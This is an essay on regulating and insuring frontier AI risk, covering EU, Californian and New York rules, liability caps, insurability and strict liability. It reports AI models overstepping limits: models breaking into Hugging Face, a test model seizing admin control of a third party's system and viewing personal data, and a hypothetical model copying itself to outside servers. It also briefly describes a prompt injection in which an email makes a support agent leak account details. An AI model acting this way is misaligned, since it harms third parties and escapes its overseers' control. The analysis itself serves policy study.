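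The Commission has mainly used its mildest enforcement power, which is to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned its strongest power, saying that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

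Checking the answers takes staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people just before the enforcement powers began. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs had supported a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They assumed that the rules would cover only about five to 15 companies, which would make the workload more manageable. The office also depends on hearing about problems. 高 reported that after two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

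### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage or loss, in a single incident (ETO, *California SB 53*, 2025). Because serious injuries count, 51 of them would meet the threshold without any deaths, so the common shorthand "50 deaths" is inaccurate.

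The incident must also be of a listed type, in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Harm from separate incidents isn't added together, so if a model helped with 1,000 frauds of $2m each, they wouldn't reach the limit even though victims would lose $2bn in total.

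According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Information counts as publicly accessible only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other AI products run. A developer therefore can't dismiss a dangerous answer just because a rival's model gives the same one.

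Developers with more than $500m in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company:

- draws on national and international standards and industry best practice
- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and applies safeguards
- reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
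- uses outside assessors
- secures model weights, responds to incidents and governs the process internally
- manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models

The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill.

This list includes neither residual risk nor an acceptance threshold. The closest item is the review of whether safeguards are adequate, but the statute does not define "adequate" or forbid a release if the safeguards are inadequate. The required thresholds are capability thresholds, not limits on the risk a company may accept. The 50-person and $1bn figures, like OpenAI's, specify a severity but no probability. "Material" presumably excludes trivial probabilities, but two lawyers could easily disagree about whether 1 in 100,000 a year is trivial when more than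 50 lives are at stake.

The state can fine a company up to $1m per violation, including violations of the company's own framework. That makes published commitments enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. It is much easier to prove that a company broke a commitment to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year than a commitment to keep it at an "acceptable level".

### New York's RAISE Act

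New York began with a stricter law. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This standard also had no numerical threshold, but a court could have ruled that a particular release violated it. The original also required a safety protocol with specific protections against critical harm, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

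Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amended version drops the bar on deployment and replaces the protocol with a published framework. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. So it doesn't mention residual risk or an acceptance threshold either. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

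New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee it. The department also regulates insurers, so it would be well placed to check whether developers could pay for the damage from a disaster, but the law does not assign it that task.

### Federal and Chinese rules

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and NIST's guidance on residual risk is voluntary. On September 24, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

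China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion. In 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets pass marks for these assessments. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The pass marks mostly cover content risks, such as banned political material and discrimination, and the document has no equivalent figure for catastrophes.

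### Who must be able to pay

| Rule | Applies from | Acceptable level | Numerical limit on residual risk | Insurance, proof of funds or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider judges | None | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Developer sets; AI Office can challenge | None | Not required |
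| SB 53 | January 2026 | Developer need not set one | None | Not required |
| RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | Developer need not set one | None | Not required |
| China's measures and 2024 document | August 2023 and 2024 | Standards committee sets pass marks | For test answers only | Not required |

The AI Act requires liability insurance only from notified bodies, the organisations that inspect certain high-risk systems before sale, and not from the companies that build those systems. Notified bodies are exempt if their government takes on the liability. Fines go to public authorities, so victims have to rely on ordinary liability law for compensation. By contrast, nobody may operate a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without proving that they have insurance or other funds to pay for an accident.

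### Whether developers mark their own work

Critics argue that rules about process let developers assess their own work. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

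Verification would catch a company that misreports its tests, but not one that honestly applies a lax standard. Suppose one developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a catastrophe, as California defines it, and another accepts 1 in 100. Over ten years, the first runs a risk of about 0.1% and the second almost 10%. Both could publish their frameworks, follow them exactly and pass an audit. In California, the second developer would have broken no rule. In the EU, the AI Office could object, but the law sets no numerical limit, so the office would have to argue that 1 in 100 is unacceptable.

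Defenders of the current approach reply that nobody can yet justify a number, and they are right that the risk is hard to measure. With an estimate as wide as the one in the earlier example, a developer could pass or fail a legal limit depending on the assumptions it chose. So even if the law set the limit, the developer would still be judging itself, because it would choose the estimate.

The reply is weaker as a reason to set no limit at all. How much risk the public should bear is partly a political question, and legislators regularly set thresholds that science can't prove correct. California counts a disaster as catastrophic if it has more than 50 victims, but it didn't show that 50 was the correct number. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a figure the Code's chairs already think will probably need updating. Both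 thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but companies know whether they have crossed them.

Regulators could also set limits on things they can measure now. A rule that required filters against biological weapons on every route to a model, with a maximum permitted outage, would have made Anthropic's eleven-month lapse a clear violation without anyone having to estimate the chance of an attack. China's pass marks work in a similar way, but a company can train its model to do well on the expected questions, so a 90% score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle questions nobody thought to include.

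Uncertainty about the estimates is therefore a good reason to delay a legal ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't justify letting developers keep their own ceilings vague. The Code already accepts numerical estimates, and the AI Office could ask each signatory for the highest probability it would accept for each type of catastrophe and the range of its estimate. The two developers in the example would then have to defend their figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 to the same regulator.

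## How contracts and insurance move AI losses, and where they stop

Without a legal duty on developers to insure, contracts and ordinary liability law mostly determine who pays for losses a model causes. Insurers then cover some of those losses, on terms that depend on how well they understand the risk.

### From the developer to the end user

Suppose the company with the support agent built it on a frontier developer's model and pays the developer $300,000 a year for access. The contract can limit what the developer owes the company in two ways. A disclaimer states that the developer does not promise correct output, so a wrong answer is not in itself a breach of contract. A liability cap sets the most the developer will pay if it breaches the contract. Business software suppliers often set the cap at the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months, which here would be $300,000.

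The company can put similar clauses in its contracts with its own business customers. The table covers the agent's five errors a year, which cost those customers $1m. It assumes that the model was at fault and that courts enforce every clause.

| Clauses in force | Developer pays | Company pays | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer caps its liability at $300,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
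| Developer disclaims errors | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Developer disclaims errors; company caps its liability at $20,000 per error | $0 | $100,000 | $900,000 |

Each clause moves the loss further from the developer. Business customers at the end of the contract chain can negotiate or buy their own insurance, but a consumer using a chatbot mostly has to accept the terms as written.

Indemnities can move a loss back towards the developer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all include them in their terms, but describes them as narrow. They mainly cover claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, and only if the customer followed the provider's terms. An indemnity might pay for the lawsuit if the support agent copied a photographer's picture into an email, but the company would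 probably have to bear the loss itself if the agent deleted a customer's order records.

Leung and colleagues attribute the narrowness to providers' refusal to accept open-ended liability for every way customers use a model. That refusal is reasonable where the customer controls the danger. The company chose to let the agent change accounts, and it could have added an approval step. The refusal is less reasonable for a fault inside the model, which the company cannot inspect or repair.

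Caps also protect a developer less than they seem to, because each cap applies to only one customer. If one fault harms 10,000 customers who each pay $300,000 a year, the developer could owe up to $3bn without exceeding any customer's cap.

### Claims that come back to the developer

A liability cap binds only the people who agreed to it. Anthropic gave an example in the prospectus for its stock market listing. An error during cybersecurity testing left a test environment connected to the internet, and four AI models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One early model version found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Anthropic notified everyone affected. The person whose data was viewed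 had presumably never agreed to limit what Anthropic would owe for such an intrusion.

Anthropic expects that its models could lead to claims for product liability, negligence, breaches of consumer protection law and failure to warn. Almazora adds that the company considers it unsettled whether the law will treat AI systems as products or services. The answer could decide many cases because, in much of the United States, a person hurt by a defective product can win without proving that the maker was careless, while someone hurt by a poor service usually has to prove carelessness.

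Agents can keep deep access to a customer's systems and run for days at a time. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported from a September draft of the prospectus that both customers and users might sue over what agents do. Anthropic warned in that draft that its liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company also didn't know when an agent's action legally binds the business that deployed it. If the support agent ordered $5m of equipment that nobody wanted, it is unclear whether the supplier could insist on payment.

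In early comments reported by Free Press Journal, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should answer for a result that nobody foresaw. That case is harder, and the developer is the more obvious defendant in it.

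A developer can ask business customers to indemnify it against third parties' claims, which shifts the loss to those customers. The indemnity covers at most what the customer can pay. If a court orders the developer to pay an injured bystander $10m, and the customer that deployed the developer's AI agent has only $2m, the developer will bear at least $8m.

Developers may also make promises that cost them more than their liability caps save. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, presumably including some to customers or partners. Under an uncapped indemnity, a customer paying $300,000 can pass the full cost of a covered $50m lawsuit to Anthropic.

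### What an insurer needs to know

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the loss it expects to pay, then adds its running costs and a return for the investors whose capital backs the policies. The insurer needs that capital because claims in a bad year can exceed the year's premiums.

Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1m because of an AI agent. Each company's expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, with less than a 0.1% chance of more than 135. So it needs roughly $135m from premiums and capital together. If investors want 8% a year for putting their capital at risk, each company's premium comes to about $10,300 before running costs.

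Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that hurts them all. The expected loss is still $10,000 each, but if the fault occurs, the insurer owes $10bn. Holding enough capital to pay that raises the annual premium to about $83,000. Most companies would sensibly refuse, because within about 12 years they would pay $1m in premiums, as much as the loss itself, which they expect once a century.

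The insurer must also be able to estimate the 1%. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $2,000 to $50,000. An insurer that charges everyone $10,300 will lose money on the riskiest companies, and those are the most likely to buy because they know more about their own agents than the insurer does.

Insurable losses must also have an upper bound, or no amount of capital would be enough to cover them. Insurers usually set one by writing a limit into the policy, but the harm can exceed that limit. If a disaster causes $1bn in losses and the policy limit is $25m, the remaining $975m falls on the policyholder, or on the victims if the policyholder cannot pay.

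Leung and colleagues use six conditions of insurability, condensed from a list that the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Losses must be independent of one another, possible to estimate, and limited in size. They must also happen by chance, the premium must suit both the insurer and the policyholder, and the policyholder must neither cause the harm on purpose nor have a reason to let it happen.

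### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, is the main public evidence of how a frontier developer sees these limits. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (reported in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

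The summary in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) says insurers may lack expertise as well as capacity. Even an insurer with $500bn to spare would have to guess the probability of a model helping someone start an epidemic, because the developers' own estimates, where they exist, are mostly in words rather than numbers.

Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders who were warned find it harder to sue later. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 94 pages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers most such filings repetitious boilerplate and thinks this one plays down the danger from AI. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, since Anthropic buys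 insurance and knows what insurers have offered it.

Anthropic has already had a large loss that its insurance did not fully cover, from an event far short of a catastrophe. On July 20, 2026, a federal judge approved a $1.5bn settlement with authors and publishers whose books Anthropic had taken from pirate websites. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press article *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). An earlier ruling had found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal but acquiring them from pirate sites was wrongful.

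Sellers reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. Insurers' reluctance to cover deliberate acts might explain part of the shortfall, as might ordinary policy limits. The developer still bore part of the loss, even though the loss was easy to measure and the list of victims was fixed.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at about $131bn, so the company could afford the whole settlement, which came to just over 1% of that. A company this rich can in effect insure itself against most lawsuits, and it has little reason to pay someone else to take on a $5m claim. But the cash is not reserved for victims. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800bn on computing power.

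As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Those people surely include a bystander injured by a model, but the duty concerns how the company makes decisions and does not entitle the bystander to any payment.

Insurers also appear to be charging more for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's leaders personally. Sellers lists its rising cost among Anthropic's disclosures.

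There is less public information about OpenAI's position. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had recently submitted a confidential draft prospectus. US rules require a company to publish such drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so a listing would make public OpenAI's account of its own insurance and indemnities.

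### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

The study by Leung and colleagues, dated May 2026 and revised in June, is the broadest survey of what insurers will cover. They listed 55 threats, from invented answers and biased decisions to rogue agents, taking most of them from security catalogues. They compared each threat with 26 insurance items: 14 products or add-ons that cover AI explicitly, six older types of policy such as cyber and crime insurance, and six actual or expected exclusions.

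This gave 1,430 combinations. Three people coded each one independently from public documents, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they used the more cautious code. In 969 combinations, the product was unrelated to the threat or the public evidence was too limited to tell. The other 461 divided as follows.

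| Code | Meaning | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public materials claim to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | The policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | The wording removes cover | 91 | 19.7% |

Copyright infringement and attacks that trick a model into misclassifying something had the most explicit cover, with nine products each. Invented answers, leaks of sensitive information and tampering with training data had eight each. These threats mostly satisfy the six conditions. When one company's chatbot invents a refund policy, that does not usually cause another company's chatbot to do the same, and the contract or the insurance limit caps the loss.

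Policies written before insurers had considered AI often don't mention it. In 2024, fraudsters used a cloned image and voice of a finance chief on a video call to obtain $25m from the engineering firm Arup. A specialist policy might now pay for the response to such a fraud, but reimbursement of the stolen money can depend on the wording of an older crime policy. Employees' unauthorised use of AI tools had no explicit cover.

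One silent threat to the support agent is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combined ability to see private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. A stranger can hide instructions in an email that make the agent send back someone's account details. Leung and colleagues found no product that explicitly covered or excluded this combination. They argue that the owner should first remove one of the three abilities, for example by requiring approval before the agent sends anything, and that insurers should ask about the combination before offering a policy. This seems right, because the safeguard is cheap.

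The 52.7% figure overstates how much cover exists, because the coders marked a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the signed contract might contain conditions that block a claim. Leung and colleagues therefore call their count an upper bound. Insurers have not published enough claims data to check it.

A follow-up by the same group compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products explicitly covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, but the researchers recorded no incidents of it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The comparison may be unfair to insurers, because drift happens quietly and rarely makes the news, but it suggests that they have been covering risks they can measure before those that occur most often.

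### Why dependence on a few models is hardest to insure

Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few models the only one of the 55 threats that poses a new problem for insurance theory. Thousands of businesses build on models from a small number of developers. If an update makes one of those models unreliable, or a regulator orders it off the market, every business that uses it can suffer a loss in the same week.

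A provider's failure is a matter of chance, and the businesses that rely on the provider do not cause it. It is still hard to insure because the losses aren't independent, their total has no clear upper bound as the number of users keeps growing, and a premium that reflected the worst case would cost more than buyers would pay, as with the $83,000 policy. Some policies don't specify whether a single business could claim after its provider failed. No product in the study covers the combined losses of many policyholders.

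Insurers already cover hurricanes, which also damage thousands of buildings at once. Each hurricane has a name, a date and a measured wind speed, and it hits one region, so an insurer can spread its risk by covering buildings in both Florida and Japan. A faulty model update is harder to insure because there is no agreed scale for its severity and it reaches users in both places at the same time.

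Customers could reduce the problem by using different developers. If half of the 10,000 companies used a second model with an independent 1% chance of failing, the insurer could prepare for a $5bn loss instead of $10bn, and the premium would fall from about $83,000 to $46,000. With four equally popular models, it would be about $28,000. These savings depend on the models failing independently. An attack that works on all of them would undo most of the benefit, just as a common cause of failure undoes most of the benefit of having several safeguards.

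Insuring the developers themselves is difficult for a different reason. There may be 10,000 companies with support agents but only a handful of frontier developers, so an insurer can't rely on averages across many policies. Even if the developers' risks were independent, one large claim could exceed decades of premiums from all of them.

Leung and colleagues compare six possible responses, from using several providers to pools, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. They expect the first visible change to be modest, such as exclusions or lower limits for failures at an AI provider. They say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at a provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurers.

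### The exclusions of 2026

Some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by refusing to cover AI risks. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. Any American insurer that uses Verisk's forms can add these exclusions to a general liability policy, the basic cover most businesses hold against claims by outsiders.

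The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in late 2025, when it filed what insurers call an absolute AI exclusion. It applies to insurance for directors, professional mistakes and fiduciary duties, and Leung and colleagues found that it removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats. Exclusions in policies for architects, engineers and other design professionals remove cover for 33. The insurers behind these exclusions cite research on how often AI models invent facts.

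The study counted only the threats that the Verisk wording clearly excludes, and found three. This probably understates the exclusion's reach, because the wording removes cover for losses "arising out of" generative AI, and an insurer could argue that almost any mistake by the support agent fits that phrase. A company that renewed its general policy in 2026 without reading the attachments may believe it still has cover for its agent.

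Something similar happened in cyber insurance after the NotPetya attack of 2017 damaged companies around the world. Insurers faced claims under policies that never mentioned cyberattacks. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large risks, then required property policies to state by 2020 whether they covered such losses. Leung and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for the same clarity about AI. Even an exclusion is more useful to buyers than a vague policy that leads to a lawsuit after an accident, because they know beforehand what isn't covered.

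### Specialist policies and their limits

Other insurers have started selling the cover that general policies are dropping. The main products in the study include these.

| Policy | Launched | Main cover | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | A model performing worse than its seller guaranteed | Set for each guarantee |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Model errors and agent failures | $25m |
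| AIUC | July 2025 | Agents' invented answers, copyright infringement and data leaks | $50m |
| Testudo | January 2026 | AI liability for mid-sized companies | None given in the study |
| HSB | March 2026 | AI liability for small businesses | None given in the study |

Unlike an ordinary liability policy, Munich Re's product covers a seller's performance guarantee. For example, a company might guarantee customers that its fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If it catches only 90%, the company owes customers whatever the guarantee promised, and Munich Re covers the company. Everyone can check whether the detector reached 95%, so the insurer can measure its loss, and each guarantee has a limit. The insurer also gets regular reports, which help it notice if many guarantees start failing together.

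The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance cover to an audit against a safety standard for AI agents. The audit also works as a safeguard if it makes companies fix their agents.

Google helps its cloud customers cover some AI losses. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer these customers insurance that has included an AI add-on since May 2025, and Google separately indemnifies them for intellectual property claims. These arrangements help businesses that build on Google's models but don't insure the public against losses Google causes.

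A $25m limit is ample for the support agent, which causes about $1m of losses a year, but the limits on these policies are tiny compared with a frontier developer's risks. AIUC's $50m limit is 5% of the $1bn at which OpenAI and California start to count a loss as catastrophic, and Anthropic's copyright settlement was 30 times that limit. When the study appeared, Armilla and AIUC had been selling this cover for less than two policy years and neither had published a record of how its claims developed, so their prices have to rest largely on judgement.

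### Cover in the billions by 2030

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by GovAI, is more optimistic about what insurers could do. It argues that explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, provided the whole industry coordinates. The proposal has eight parts: collecting incident data, modelling catastrophes, setting standards, designing contracts, choosing which risks to accept, pricing them, monitoring policyholders and managing claims. It cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, as one precedent. Insurers had an interest in these tests because wiring that did not overheat led to fewer fire claims.

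Raising the limit from $50m to $2bn by the end of 2030 would mean multiplying it by about 2.5 every year. Yet the report itself says that insurability is currently falling, because agents are becoming more capable faster than they are becoming reliable, customers depend on few models, and insurers usually rely on past data, which soon becomes obsolete when a technology changes fast. The forecast is therefore best read as a target that depends on several industries doing things they have not yet done.

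Improving the incident data may be the best place to start. If insurers could narrow their estimate of the chance of a $1m loss from 0.2–5% to 0.8–1.2%, the range of expected losses would shrink from $2,000–50,000 to $8,000–12,000, and a buyer and an insurer might agree on a price. Better data would help much less with a fault that hits every customer at once, because even an insurer that knew the chance was exactly 1% would need $10bn to cover claims in the year it happened.

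The billions in the forecast are for the ordinary business of AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control separately, and suggests that they need purpose-built arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers or a government backstop. A company could therefore have $2bn of cover for its agents' mistakes in 2030 but none for the disasters the safety frameworks address.

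## Who pays when losses exceed insurance and company assets

A company must pay any damages beyond its insurance coverage from its own assets. If those aren't enough, it goes bankrupt, and the people it harmed share what is left with its other creditors. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because nobody can collect more than it owns, whatever a court orders. The company therefore has less reason to take care, since it gains little financially by preventing a loss it could never pay.

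### A $10 trillion disaster and a $1 trillion company

Suppose a developer worth $1tn has no insurance against a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10tn of harm. The expected harm is $10tn ÷ 10,000, or $1bn a year. But the developer can lose at most $1tn, so its own expected loss is only $100m a year. The other $900m falls on people outside the company.

A safeguard that cost $200m a year and halved the chance of disaster would prevent $500m of expected harm, so it would be worth buying. But it would save the developer only $50m, so a developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

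The gap depends on how large the disaster is, even when the expected harm stays the same.

| Harm | Chance a year | Expected harm a year | Developer's part | Everyone else's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 1 in 100 | $1bn | $1bn | $0 |
| $1tn | 1 in 1,000 | $1bn | $1bn | $0 |
| $10tn | 1 in 10,000 | $1bn | $100m | $900m |
| $100tn | 1 in 100,000 | $1bn | $10m | $990m |

A developer choosing between designs with the same expected harm would therefore save money by picking the one whose disasters are rarer and larger.

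Victims are the first to bear the losses they cannot recover. Governments then tend to provide emergency relief, or a rescue if the economy depends on the industry, which shifts part of the loss to taxpayers. Neither group has agreed to bear this risk or receives a premium for it, although a fair premium in this example would be $900m a year. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a government cannot credibly promise to withhold help after a major disaster. Companies that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful, an effect economists call charity hazard.

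Victims might not collect even the $1tn, because much of a technology company's market value consists of investors' hopes for future profits, which a disaster would destroy. The owners would lose the full $1tn, but if the company's cash, data centres and patents raised only $200bn, victims would recover 2% of their losses. The threat of bankruptcy can therefore deter owners with a loss much larger than the amount victims would receive.

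### Whether the largest developers could pay

Trout examined whether real companies could each survive an unexpected $20bn judgment. Trout estimates that this is roughly the most commercial insurers would cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay a $20bn judgment. Trout thought that a judgment of that size could bankrupt many of the start-ups, whose main assets were algorithms, brands and employees who could leave. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money, but only if the disaster had not scared investors away. Trout nevertheless concluded that companies' inability to pay damages, known as judgment-proofness, was not the industry's main problem, having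 previously argued that it was.

The figures for start-ups are now out of date, but newer ones support this conclusion. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60bn, and by the time of its stock market filing the company had more than twice that in cash. But the $20bn test measures how much insurers can cover, and a disaster could cost far more. Trout's later article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), puts the cost of the NotPetya cyberattack at about $10bn worldwide and that of the coronavirus pandemic at about $16tn in the United States alone. All US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1tn. If a model helped someone start a comparable pandemic, the developer would be judgment-proof however rich it was.

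Trout also doubts that a lack of assets explains much of how developers behave. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of an accident, because other pressures matter more. Developers are racing for market share. Each bears the full cost of its safety research while competitors share the benefit. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. The argument rests on intuition, but it is plausible, and it means that making developers able to pay would not by itself make them careful.

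### Liability without proof of carelessness

A developer's assets can be used to compensate victims only if a court holds the developer liable. Under ordinary negligence rules, victims have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability would make the developer pay for certain harms however careful it had been. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

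Suppose victims could prove negligence in 40% of the possible $10tn disasters. The developer's expected loss would then be $40m a year. Strict liability would raise it to $100m, because victims would no longer have to prove negligence. The expected loss would go no higher, because the developer would still have only $1tn with which to pay them.

Removing the need for victims to prove negligence could also change what insurers do. Trout describes how some cyber insurers provide lawyers after a breach who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, since a written report could become evidence of negligence. This saves the insurer money but keeps the company from learning from the breach. If victims didn't have to prove negligence, hiding such evidence would be less useful, and insurers would have more reason to spend money on prevention.

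The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, so the caps and disclaimers that protect developers against claims by business customers would not apply.

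Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. A business that lost $200,000 because of the support agent would still have to rely on its contract. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI.

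In the United States, developers mostly face ordinary state liability law. According to Trout, a California bill that preceded SB 53 would have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophic harms, but the governor vetoed it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to add regulation to existing liability law without weakening that law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault. He thinks that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability is not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, calling liability "a vital tool" that is not sufficient alone.

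Under this position, a company that followed every regulation could still lose in court. The position is less demanding than strict liability, however. If a developer took reasonable care and its model still caused a $10tn disaster, victims would get nothing from the developer under a purely fault-based rule. Amodei also supports existing product liability rules, some of which don't require proof of carelessness, so how much his position would protect victims depends partly on whether American courts treat a model as a product.

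### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to make developers pay for disasters they could never afford. After smaller accidents that reveal a much larger risk, courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss. Weil and colleagues recommend expanding such damages to address uninsurable catastrophic risks.

Suppose a model copies itself onto outside servers and does $10m of damage before staff shut it down. If the same fault could have led to the $10tn disaster, the court would make the developer pay for that risk as well as the $10m. In the earlier example, the developer avoids paying for $900m of expected losses a year. If there is a 1-in-100 chance each year of a near miss like this, punitive damages of $90bn would cost the developer an average of $900m a year. Adding the $100m it already faces gives the full $1bn of expected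 losses.

Charging damages for near misses works because the developer can still pay after one. It therefore depends on disasters being preceded by near misses. If near misses occurred only once in 2,000 years, the damages would have to be $1.8tn, and the developer would again be unable to pay.

A court would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster was. If experts put the chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, the right award would be between $9bn and $900bn. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the actual loss would be lawful. An award of $90bn would be 9,000 times an actual loss of $10m.

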